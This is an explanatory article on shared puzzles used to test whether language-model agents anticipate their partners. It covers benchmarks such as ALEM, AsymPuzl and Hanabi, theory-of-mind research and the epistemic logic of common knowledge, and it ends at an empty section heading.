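# Shared puzzles as tests of whether language-model agents anticipate their partners

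## Language-model agents and the puzzles they share

A shared puzzle is a task with one common goal that no participant can reach alone. For example, two people locked in separate rooms face a shared puzzle if each has the switch for the other's door. Researchers have recently given such puzzles to programs that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to test whether a program works out what its partner knows, still needs to hear and will do next.

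The question matters in practice because people increasingly put these programs to work side by side, and a program that is good at a task may not be good at sharing it. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of identical models in ALEM, a simulated survival world where some jobs need several agents at once. On the hardest setting, teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks and 4.2% for joint ones. Teams of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned slightly more for ordinary tasks (13.8%) and about four times as much for joint ones (17.5%).

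### A turn of play

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompt, reads the answer, carries out the chosen step, stores what the model will need later and calls the model again. In each cycle, the model reads an observation and chooses an action or a message.

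In ALEM, the harness starts each turn by giving the model a prompt with the rules, what the agent can currently see, its last eight observations and actions, any messages from teammates, a private scratchpad and a list of legal moves. The model must return exactly one valid action, and may add reasoning, a message to the team and a new note for the scratchpad. The harness then carries out the action in the simulated world and writes a new prompt for the next step.

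The practice of letting a model reason in words between its actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which added free text to the things an agent may do at each step and called such a text a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and only adds to the context from which the model picks its next move. This matters when the agent has a partner. An action changes the world and a message changes what the partner will read next, but an agent can reason its way to the right plan in its thoughts without its partner learning of it.

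"Partner" here means another agent with the same goal, whose observations and reasoning the first agent cannot see.

### The formal definition

The standard mathematical model of a shared puzzle has a forbidding name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

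- a set of agents;
- a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a rule that gives the probability of every next state, given the present state and the actions of all the agents together;
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability that each agent sees this or that after a step;
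- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
- a horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.

At every step, all agents choose their actions at the same time. Each follows its own policy, a rule that takes the agent's own history of actions and observations and returns an action. A joint policy is one such rule per agent, and its value is the total reward the team can expect from it. The problem is cooperative because the agents share this reward. It is hard because Ana's policy can use only Ana's own history. A message is treated as another action, one that changes the partner's next observation.

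Histories matter because the latest observation may no longer contain what an agent needs, such as a colour that a partner named five steps ago. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. But using histories makes the search for a good plan enormous. If two agents each have two possible actions and two possible observations, and play for four steps, each agent must choose an action at 15 possible histories. Each therefore has 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768, possible policies, and the pair has more than a billion joint policies. In the worst case, the effort needed to find the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially, far faster than for a single agent with the same limited view of the world. Language-model agents use general knowledge and a few lines of reasoning at each step instead of attempting this search,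 and experimenters test how well that works.

Researchers also use tests that loosely fit the definition. In ALEM, for instance, each agent collects its own reward by default, and only the agents that took part in a joint job share its bonus.

### Ana and Ben

A very small puzzle can show most of what can go right or wrong. Ana and Ben are two language-model agents in separate locked rooms. Each room has a red, a green and a blue button. One of the buttons in Ana's room opens Ben's door, and one of the buttons in Ben's room opens Ana's. The wall of Ana's room shows the colour of the button that opens Ana's door, and the wall of Ben's room shows the colour of the button that opens Ben's. Each agent can therefore see which button its partner should press, but has no use for that information in its own room. Facts that one agent has seen or heard and its partner has not are private information.

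Both agents know these rules. A random draw has picked each colour independently. The agents can send each other short messages, and each may press one button once. (With unlimited presses, each could try all three colours without communicating.) The team scores 1 if both doors open and 0 otherwise. In the terms of the formal definition, the state consists of the two colours, the positions of the doors and the presses already used. Ana observes her own wall and door and any messages Ben has sent. Her actions are pressing one of the three buttons, sending a message and waiting.

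If both guess blindly, each is right one time in three, so both go free with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They are certain to go free if each first sends one well-chosen message. Ana writes that her door needs red, Ben writes that his needs blue, and both then press the correct color.

The choice of message matters. Suppose each agent may send only one message, and Ana uses hers to ask Ben which colour opens his door. Ben answers, Ana presses the right button, and Ben walks out. But Ana has no message left to tell Ben her colour, so he has to guess it, and the chance of success drops to 1/3.

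The agents can also reach 1/3 without messages if each presses the colour on its own wall. Both presses are right whenever the two walls show the same colour, which they do in three cases out of nine. No plan without messages can do better, since neither agent can be right more than a third of the time without information from the other room. If Ana follows this rule while Ben picks at random, the chance falls back to 1/9. The rule gives Ana no information about Ben's wall and helps only because Ben follows it too. Since they cannot arrange this beforehand, Ana would have to expect him to follow it.

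Two failures will be familiar to anyone who has worked in a team. In the first, Ana can see the word "red" and writes "press the button". The message seems complete to her, but Ben has three buttons and can't tell which one to press. In the second, each partner waits because it expects the other to speak first. Both could send their own colour without hearing anything, so they have no good reason to wait. If neither starts, the turns run out and the team scores zero, which is worse than they could expect from guessing.

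Published puzzles have the same elements. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) place agents in a simulated house, confine each to certain rooms, give each some private facts, limit the number of messages, and let an object in one room operate something in another. They expect an agent without a working model of its partners to repeat what everyone already knows, or to wait idly for instructions it doesn't need.

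The puzzle most similar to the door puzzle is *AsymPuzl*, by Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025). Two agents, Alice and Bob, must each reconstruct a row of coloured shapes. Alice knows the positions and shapes but not the colours, while Bob knows the shapes and colours but not the positions. If both send everything they have, two turns are enough for a row of any length. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did this and solved all thirty five-piece puzzles. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 43.3% of them when the experimenters gave no feedback on its progress, and GPT-3.5-turbo solved none. The less successful models tended to pass on one fact at a time, and the weakest mostly ignored what their partner had written. Alice always moves first and Bob has her message before he replies, so they cannot get stuck waiting for each other as Ana and Ben can.

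### Theory of mind

Psychologists have studied slips like Ana's over the button for decades, mostly in children. Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others know, believe, want or intend. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them lets us predict what others will do. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor facing various problems, such as being unable to get out of a locked cage, and offered it several photographs after each. The chimpanzee consistently chose the photograph of the solution, such as a key for the cage. Premack and Woodruff concluded that it had understood what the actor was trying to do, but it may have chosen the key just because it associated keys with locks.

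A better test needs a case where what the subject knows and what the other person believes lead to different answers. Wimmer and Perner (1983) found one in *Beliefs about beliefs*. In the best-known version of their story, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child is then asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who answers from its own knowledge points to the new place. To point to the old one, the child has to keep track of a belief it knows is false. None of the three- to four-year-olds gave the right answer in both of the stories they heard, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original hiding place in only about a fifth of cases.

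Researchers still dispute exactly what the false-belief test measures. Part of the difficulty may come from the "curse of knowledge", the trouble people have setting aside what they know when they judge what someone else knows. The message "Press the button" reflects the same trouble. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children pass a false-belief task as often as older ones if the task does not require them to overcome this curse. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, examine why children who master the false-belief test then begin to fail control versions in which the character's belief is true. One explanation is that the children never represent beliefs and instead follow a simpler rule that people who saw what happened will succeed and people who did not will fail. The rival explanation is that they do understand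 beliefs but are confused by the odd control question.

A crude rule also works in the door puzzle. An agent that always begins by reporting everything on its wall will do its part perfectly without needing to represent Ben's knowledge. The perfect scores in *AsymPuzl* may have the same explanation, because sending everything at once is a good strategy there too. Success in puzzles that allow this strategy is weak evidence of theory of mind. Stronger evidence has to come from puzzles in which messages are limited or the partner's needs vary, so that no fixed habit will work.

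Giving Maxi's story to a language model directly does not avoid the problem. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the story and its correct answer appear all over the internet, so they are very probably in the model's training data.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Before language models could play games, researchers studied cooperation using agents that learned a single game by playing it a huge number of times and adjusting to the score. Two games became standard, and *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes both.

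Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five sequences, one per colour, from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number, and three wrongly played cards end the game. As in the door puzzle, what a player can see is useful mainly to somebody else. Overcooked is a kitchen simulation in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait twenty time steps, and then plate and deliver the soup. Little is hidden, and the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way, so a cook has to track the partner's actions more than the partner's knowledge.

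The best trained agents reached nearly perfect scores at Hanabi in self-play, where all the players are copies of the same agent. In both games, however, agents trained this way failed to adapt to partners they had not met. Copies that learn together can settle on private signals and routines, like the rule of pressing the colour on one's own wall, which are useless with a partner who has learned different ones. A high score in self-play is therefore weak evidence that an agent can anticipate what a stranger will do.

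Language-model agents showed the opposite pattern when Agashe and colleagues tested them. They coped with unfamiliar partners without any training on the games. In Overcooked, GPT-4-turbo outscored the trained self-play agents in three of five kitchens. The language models struggled in Hanabi, where a player must reason about what the partner believes. Agashe and colleagues also built a game in which agents chase a quarry through a maze. Buttons in other rooms control the doors, so an agent sometimes does better by opening a door for its partner than by chasing the quarry itself.

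Hanabi and Overcooked make different demands, and a single score for "cooperation" does not show which of them an agent has met. The door puzzle is small enough to test them one at a time. The first test is whether Ana knows that Ben cannot see her wall. The second is whether she acts on that knowledge and names the colour. She might answer correctly when an experimenter asks what Ben knows, and still write "press the button". The third is whether she can predict whether Ben will next speak, press or keep waiting for her.

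## When a puzzle needs more than one agent

Liu and Zhao (2024) gave language models a puzzle much like Ana and Ben's in *Grounding Large Language Models In Embodied Environment With Imperfect World Models*. They adapted *Tower of the Sorcerer*, a computer game in which a warrior explores a tower, gathers keys and fights monsters. The models received a text description of each scene. In one cooperative task, two warriors are locked in different rooms and must work together to trigger the mechanism that opens each warrior's door. Liu and Zhao built such tasks because they thought that a model working with others must form suitable expectations of them, and earlier work had found language models weak at this.

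Their results offer little evidence about the doors, because they were mainly interested in training models. Language-model agents explored simplified versions of the game and of a driving simulator, and turned what happened into questions and answers. Liu and Zhao trained models on these and tested them in fuller versions. The trained models completed between 38% and 46% of the multi-agent tasks, depending on which model had produced the questions and answers, and between 51% and 78% of the tasks in the ordinary game. The multi-agent figure covers cooperative tasks from both the game and the simulator, and Liu and Zhao give no separate score for the locked rooms. They also don't say what each warrior could see or whether the two could exchange messages, so a successful pair might have carefully discussed what to do, or each warrior might simply have walked to the nearest switch.

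### Joint necessity

The locked rooms have joint necessity, the property that no agent can succeed alone. A two-agent puzzle has this property if neither agent has any chance of success while the other waits forever, even with the best possible policy. The locked rooms meet this condition because neither agent controls its own door. Joint necessity also depends on the scoring. If the team earned a point for each open door, Ana could press a button at random and earn a third of a point on average without Ben's help.

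Many tasks with several agents fail this check. In the maze used in *s³* (2026), all the agents start in the same room and look for an exit, and the first to reach it solves the task for the whole team. Extra agents may shorten the search, but one would be enough. One agent would also be enough for an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, but an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work.

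ALEM, the survival world from the previous section, has "hard" jobs that give no reward unless enough agents take part, and "soft" jobs that give a lone agent some reward and a group more. In a soft job, an agent can take the smaller reward alone or try for the larger one, trusting its partner to turn up and risking that it won't.

Joint necessity in this sense concerns only actions. Ana and Ben must both press a button, but they do not strictly have to talk, since they will succeed one time in three if each silently presses the colour on their own wall. A designer who wants to force communication must also ensure that no silent plan works.

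### Closed rooms and remote controls

The door puzzle needs both agents because they are confined to separate rooms and the buttons in each room work the other room's door. Neither condition would be enough alone. If Ana could walk between the rooms and press twice, she could read both walls and open both doors herself. If the buttons in her room worked her own door, she could read the colour off her wall, press the matching button and leave.

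Closed rooms require Ana to picture what Ben can see and reach from his room. Remote controls require her to notice that he needs something even when nothing in her own room shows it. Together they prevent her from doing his job herself, but only if the barriers are enforced. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeamBench* that developers often assign roles to agents only in the prompt. One agent can then do another's work, and the team's pass rate won't reveal it. Their 851 task templates separate the roles through the operating system's access controls. Juneja and colleagues instruct the model that writes their household puzzles to give every agent a contribution that only it can make.

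The two maze games of Agashe and colleagues use remote controls less rigidly. CollabCapture, the chase from the previous section, has four scenarios that differ in which doors start open. Besides opening doors for each other, the two agents may need to trap the quarry between them or shut a door to cut off its escape. In CollabEscape, which has two scenarios, the agents are hunted. They must repair two generators in different rooms to open an exit, and the team wins if either agent gets out, so an agent may do best by luring the pursuer away from its partner.

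Each model played 12 games of capture and six of escape, with three trials of each scenario. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o caught the quarry in every game, Mixtral 8x7B in 92% and GPT-3.5-turbo in 67%. A simple greedy program caught it in half, so many of the games required no subtle teamwork. Escape was harder, and the greedy program never escaped. GPT-4-turbo escaped in five of six games, GPT-4o in four, Mixtral in three and GPT-3.5-turbo in two.

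Agashe and colleagues had added a step to the prompt that made the model interpret its partner's actions or position before choosing its own move. Without this step, GPT-4-turbo escaped in only three games of six. It still won every game of capture, but took 4.75 turns on average instead of 3.5. The step seems to have helped most in the escape game, which is harder, although a difference of two games is weak evidence.

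Some kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked have joint necessity and others don't. In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and neither can make and deliver a soup alone. GPT-4-turbo scored 180 there, more than the best agents trained by self-play (169.5). It scored lower than them in two kitchens where either cook could do the whole job but the two could easily block each other (173 against 217, and 140 against 191). This model apparently had less trouble needing a partner than sharing space with one. When each cook has a fixed side of the counter, the layout determines who does what.

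Agashe and colleagues also tested the models' understanding outside play. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 66 situations, 28 from the card game Hanabi, 25 from Overcooked and 13 from the maze games. The first question was about the surroundings and the rules, the second about what the partner intended or needed, and the third about the best next move. The models did best on the surroundings and noticeably worse on the partner. Most did worst on the next move, where some scored below random guessing. A model may therefore correctly answer that a button opens a distant door, and even that its partner is behind that door, without choosing to press the button.

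### Split information

A puzzle can also divide the facts, so that each agent holds something its partner needs. Ana then has to work out which of her facts Ben lacks. Agents can avoid sharing facts by guessing. If each room has *n* buttons and each agent may press *k* of them, two agents who guess independently both succeed with probability (*k*/*n*)². With three buttons, the probability is 1/9 for one press each, 4/9 for two and 1 for three. With ten buttons and one press each, it is 1/100, and even the silent plan of matching colours works only one time in ten. Designers can therefore make conversation more useful by adding possible answers or penalising wrong ones.

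*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) does both, using the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player, the Defuser, can see and handle a bomb but has no instructions, while the other, the Expert, has the manual but cannot see the bomb. A bomb carries up to eleven independent puzzles, and the team loses after three mistakes or when the timer runs out. The right step often depends on a detail elsewhere on the bomb, such as whether the last digit of its serial number is odd. The Defuser cannot know that this digit matters, and the Expert cannot see it, so a good Expert has to ask for details that the Defuser would not think to mention.

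Memory is another possible shortcut. The game came out in 2015, so a model may have seen its manual in its training data and could then defuse parts of the bomb without an Expert. Parekh and colleagues can withhold the manual, the partner or both to test how much a model can do from memory. In the door puzzle, drawing the colours at random prevents this shortcut, because Ben cannot have learned in training what is on Ana's wall.

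Parekh and colleagues tested five families of models, and none defused a single entry-level bomb in real time, though nine out of ten pairs of human players could. Several things contribute to this gap. The clock keeps running while a model writes, and the Defuser works from screenshots of a three-dimensional object that it must turn around to inspect. To separate these difficulties, Parekh and colleagues also paused the clock while the models wrote, and tried bombs with only one puzzle. The models still struggled with a single puzzle and unlimited time to think, so slowness cannot be the whole explanation. They misread images and text, lost track of what had happened, overlooked ambiguous or implausible statements from their partner, and rarely recovered from mistakes.

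A game that ends with three mistakes suggests that the Defuser acted on a false belief, and one that ends in a timeout suggests that the pair talked or acted too slowly. But the false belief may be about the bomb rather than the partner. If the Defuser calls a blue wire black, the Expert can reason correctly about what its partner knows and still give the wrong instruction.

Agents also struggle with split information in plain text. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, then voted for one of two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin, because discussion pulled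 them towards what everybody already knew. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. To do better, an agent in a group had to realise that the others didn't know its fact and that the fact was important enough to press.

More conversation does not necessarily help. *SILO-BENCH* (2026) tests many agents on computations whose data is divided among them. The agents communicated actively but often failed to use what they exchanged to reach a correct result. On the most complex tasks, teams of more than 50 agents never succeeded.

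### Handovers in sequence

In a handover, one agent's action makes the next agent's action possible. Suppose a cover hides the buttons in Ben's room, and it lifts for three steps after Ana presses hers. Ana should press only when Ben already knows his colour and is ready to use it. If the cover stayed up, she would not have to think about his readiness, because he could finish whenever he liked. An agent could also avoid thinking about its partner by carrying out both halves of the sequence itself, so designers give the agents different tools or abilities.

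*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind for language models. Three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie search five connected rooms for five bombs. Defusing a bomb takes one, two or three cuts with wire cutters of particular colours in a particular order, and the agents start with different cutters. An agent that finds a red-then-blue bomb and has only the red cutter must get a teammate with a blue one to come to the room. The team has 30 rounds. In each round, an agent can move, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and can also broadcast a message to the team. It sees the contents of its own room and its teammates' locations and tools, but learns what they have done or found only if they report it. The team earns ten points for each correct cut on a bomb it defuses, and a perfect game scores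 90.

Li and colleagues ran three trials with each team of language models and compared the results with those of random, trained and centrally planned teams:

| Team | Average score | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 with written beliefs | 90 | 12.3 |
| Agents trained on the game | 90 | 11.0 |
| Central planner with all the information | 90 | 6.0 |

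The random team's score shows that a team can earn points on this test without cooperating. One agent with the right cutter can defuse a single-colour bomb, and agents that move and cut at random will defuse some of the multi-colour bombs too. ChatGPT's 43 points are therefore hardly evidence of cooperation. GPT-4's perfect score is better evidence, though the team needed nearly all the available rounds.

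The fourth row comes from a change to the prompt. Each agent could remember only the last two rounds, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 keep written notes on what it believed about the task, such as the colours of the bombs it had inspected, and update them after every observation. The team then finished in less than half the time and came close to agents that had trained on the game for 45 million steps. The improvement may have little to do with understanding teammates. The notes recorded facts about rooms and bombs, and the share of GPT-4's moves that were legal rose from 72% to 86%. An agent that remembers where the bombs are and makes fewer illegal moves will finish sooner even if it understands Bravo and Charlie no better.

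### Actions that must coincide

Two agents depend on each other most tightly when they must act at the same time. Suppose the doors open only if Ana and Ben press the right buttons at the same step. They have exchanged colours and have ten steps left, but have not agreed on a time. If each picks a step at random, they have a one in ten chance of picking the same one. Watching Ben and responding no longer helps Ana, because by the time she sees him press, it is too late. She has to anticipate his press. A message such as "press at step five" can give her reason to expect him to press then, if she also believes that he will read it in time and follow it.

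An agent can avoid having to anticipate its partner by pressing the button at every step, or by holding it down until the partner presses too. One agent can then stay in position while the other arrives at any time. A designer can prevent this by limiting the number of presses or making each one expire quickly.

*VillagerAgent* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in escape rooms built in the video game Minecraft. In a basic room, two agents must press switches in different places at the same time to open a door, with a default window of 30 seconds. Over 25 tasks, pairs reached 73% of the checkpoints on the way out when running GPT-4, 69% with Gemini Pro and 68% with GLM-4. These figures measure progress through the rooms, and a pair can reach many checkpoints without escaping.

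The software also gave the agents a great deal of help. One component divided the task into steps, another assigned the steps to agents, and a third pooled what each agent could see. If the pair pressed their switches together, it may be because the software had sent each agent to its switch. Such a result shows that a language model can organise joint work centrally, but it provides little evidence that one agent can predict another.

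ALEM has no such planner, and it combines simultaneous actions with handovers. Tessera and colleagues arrange its joint tasks by the number of steps between the linked actions. The gap is zero when two agents, or the whole team, must strike the same rock or monster at the same time. It is small in a handover, where one agent starts to mine a rock and another must finish before a countdown ends. It can be very large when one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that another uses much later. These requirements are reassigned every episode, so an agent cannot learn a fixed rule such as "iron always needs two agents".

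The difficulty is set by a number, α, which can be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and changing it doesn't alter the map. As α rises, more jobs need the whole team, handover windows shrink, and agents that attempt soft jobs alone fail more often. Specialists always succeed at jobs in their own field, while other agents succeed with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.9, an agent working outside its speciality fails nine times in ten, so it has good reason to fetch the specialist.

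Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in teams of identical copies. The table gives the percentage of the available reward that each earned.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, hard setting | Joint tasks, easy | Joint tasks, medium | Joint tasks, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 18.0 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
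| Qwen3.6-35B | 6.3 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| *Average of the 13* | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
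| *Agents trained for a billion steps* | 13.6 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 comes second on ordinary tasks and shares tenth place on joint ones in the hard setting. Its teams readily shared materials, trading more than any others (about 49 times per episode, against 29 for Gemini's), but they revived fallen teammates only half as often. Handing over materials and being in the right place when a partner needs help are evidently different skills.

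The language models' average on joint tasks barely changes between the easy and hard settings, while the trained agents do worse as the timing gets stricter. Most language models were probably failing before a shorter window could make a difference. ALEM shows its agents how many agents a nearby job needs, how long a handover has left, and each teammate's health, speciality and requests, so they have much less to infer about what a job requires. They still have to agree on a job and turn up for it. Tessera and colleagues switched off features one at a time, and communication made the largest difference to joint tasks. Teams that mixed different models performed at about the average of their members' levels, so one strong member did not make the others perform better.

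### Two bodies without two minds

A puzzle can need two agents without requiring either to think about the other. A clear example from robotics, with no language model involved, is in *Capability Composition in Heterogeneous Teams via Barrier-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026), where two agents must pass through a doorway in a wall. The door is open only if, one step earlier, an agent was standing on a pad in front of the wall or in the doorway itself. Neither agent could get through alone, and the timing has to be right. In a typical solution, one agent stands on the pad while the other enters the doorway, then the one in the doorway holds the door open for the first to follow.

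The program that solves this has no representation of what either agent knows or expects. It generates paths for both agents with a neural network trained on 4,000 recordings of a single agent moving around the room without the wall, and it steers them towards obeying the rules. About 30% of the results were valid, and in every valid one an agent stood on the pad while the other went to hold the door. An observer who saw only the movements might describe this as one agent waiting considerately for its partner.

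The door puzzle has the same weakness, because two short programs could replace Ana and Ben by reporting what is on their walls and pressing the colour they receive.

A small change to the puzzle defeats the programs. Suppose Ana's wall lists ten randomly chosen colours, a number on Ben's wall determines which of them opens her door, and her one message can name only one colour. A program that always sends the first colour gives Ben the right one in 40% of games, because the first entry is the one he needs in a tenth of games and happens to be the same colour in a third of the rest. To do better, Ana must learn Ben's number before she chooses her message. A longer program could do that too, but it would have to keep track of something about Ben.

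## Knowing what a partner knows

Logicians write K_Ben(c) for "Ben knows that c is true". In the door puzzle, let c be the fact that Ana's door needs the red button. K_Ben(c) is false at the start of the puzzle, and Ben can press red with confidence only once it becomes true.

### The knowledge operator

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave the operator K a precise meaning for networks of computers, and the same meaning works for language-model agents. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the real one, meaning every situation that fits the rules and in which the agent would have seen and heard exactly the same things. The real situation is always among these, so an agent cannot know something false, however confident it is.

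The two walls in the door puzzle can show nine combinations of colours. Ben sees blue on his own wall, which leaves three, one for each colour that Ana's door might need. Since c is true in only one of them, Ben does not know it. If Ana writes "my door needs red", and Ben can rely on her to tell the truth, only one combination is left and K_Ben(c) holds. If she writes "press the button", all three are left and he still does not know c.

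The operator can also apply to statements about knowledge. Ana cannot see Ben's wall, so she too has three combinations to consider. In all of them, Ben does not know her colour until she tells him. So she knows that he does not know it, written K_Ana(not K_Ben(c)), and this gives her a reason to write to him and name the colour. Epistemic depth is the number of nested operators, so K_Ben(c) has a depth of one and K_Ana(not K_Ben(c)) has a depth of two.

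When a task rewards a good average, knowledge is useful but not essential. Ben, for example, can guess the colour and be right one time in three. If a rule forbade wrong presses, he would need to know the colour. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proved that if a fact must be true whenever an agent takes some action, the agent must also know the fact whenever it takes that action. To see why, imagine that Ben presses red without knowing the colour. Then in some other possible situation that looks the same to him, Ana's door needs another colour, such as green. If his choice depends only on what he has seen and heard, he would press red there too and break the rule.

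Under this definition, as Halpern and Moses point out, a computer can know something without being aware of it or doing any work to obtain the knowledge. Moses even applies the definition to a light switch, which "knows" that the lamp is not lit when the switch is off. In this sense K_Ana(not K_Ben(c)) is true from the first turn, even if a two-line program takes Ana's place. The formula describes what a perfect reasoner could conclude from Ana's information. A language model with the same information may never draw that conclusion, or may draw it and still write "press the button". So even if a designer proves that solving a puzzle requires particular knowledge, an agent that solves it need not have reasoned about knowledge.

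### Stepping on the plates together

The puzzle can be extended with a final step. Each door leads to a separate passage with a plate on the floor, and the exit opens only if Ana and Ben step on their plates in the same turn. The plates work in only one turn, chosen at random, and a display shows only Ana which turn that is. If either agent steps at the wrong time, or without the other, the exit locks for good. The agents cannot see each other, and any message may now be lost without either of them being notified.

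The display shows 20, so Ana writes "step on turn 20". If her message arrives, Ben knows the turn, but Ana does not know that he knows, so she may step alone. Ben can send a confirmation. If it arrives, Ana knows that Ben knows, but Ben cannot tell whether it arrived, and without it Ana would stay off her plate. She can confirm his confirmation, but then she cannot tell whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge, and whoever sent the last one is always unsure whether it arrived.

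Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. In the original story, two generals on separate hills will win only if they attack together, and the messenger who runs between them may be captured. Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose Ana and Ben follow fixed rules that guarantee neither ever steps alone. If no message arrives, Ben does not know the turn, so neither of them steps. Now suppose that *k* delivered messages are never enough for them to step, but *k* + 1 sometimes are. The sender of the last message steps without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also step if it had been lost. The partner would then have to step too, so *k* messages would have been enough, which is a contradiction. Agents with such a guarantee therefore never step, even when every message arrives.

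Ana and Ben lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end, so no finite number of these layers is enough. Halpern and Moses proved that generals with a correct plan can attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that if messages can get lost in this way, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

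This matters less if the agents can accept a small risk. If each message has an independent 10% chance of vanishing, Ana can send three copies and step on turn 20 regardless. All three will vanish only one time in a thousand. Limiting the risk is harder if an opponent chooses which messages to destroy. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, show that agents with *R* rounds of messages can reduce the chance that only one of them acts to 1/*R*, and that no method can guarantee a lower chance. In the method they analyse, one agent secretly draws a number from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Each agent acts only if it knows this number and has at least that many layers of knowledge. The agents' layer counts never differ by more than one, so one agent acts alone only if the counts differ and the number equals the higher count. With ten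 rounds, this happens at most one time in ten.

A reliable channel and a shared clock remove the problem. Suppose every message arrives exactly one turn after it is sent, both agents see the same turn counter, and these rules are common knowledge. Ana writes to Ben on turn 3. On turn 4 Ben has the message, Ana knows that he has it, Ben knows that she knows, and so on at every further level, so both can step on turn 20 without sending any confirmations.

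Messages that always arrive can still fail to create common knowledge if their delivery time is uncertain. Halpern and Moses consider messages that arrive either at once or after a short delay. Suppose the delay is one turn and the message does not include the time Ana sent it. If she sends it on turn 3, she can be sure on turn 4 that Ben has it. But Ben must allow for the possibility that it reached him at once, so he cannot be sure that she is sure until one turn after he receives it, which may be turn 5. Every further "Ana knows that Ben knows" takes another turn, so the content never becomes common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message includes the words "sent on turn 3", both know that it must have arrived by turn 4, and its content becomes common knowledge then.

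A harness can easily deliver every message and number the turns, so language-model agents need not face the generals' problem. But Ana may still doubt that Ben will read her message properly and act on it, because no channel can guarantee that he will.

Many tasks do not require simultaneous action. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, describe two generals who must each start preparing at least an hour before an attack at sundown. Around noon, one sends the other a messenger who is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours. The first general can start preparing when the messenger leaves, and the second can start when the messenger arrives. Gonczarowski and Moses propose a broader definition of common knowledge that covers such cases. It is based on what one agent knows when it sends a message and what the other knows when it receives it, whenever that may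 be.

If agents only have to act in a certain order, a limited depth of nested knowledge is enough. Suppose Ana may press a button only if some fact is true, and Ben may act only after she presses it. If no errors are allowed, Moses's results imply that Ana must know the fact and that Ben must know that she knew it. A third agent who had to follow Ben would need three layers of knowledge. In principle, a designer could therefore set the depth of a task by choosing how many agents must act in turn.

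### Building tasks to a chosen depth

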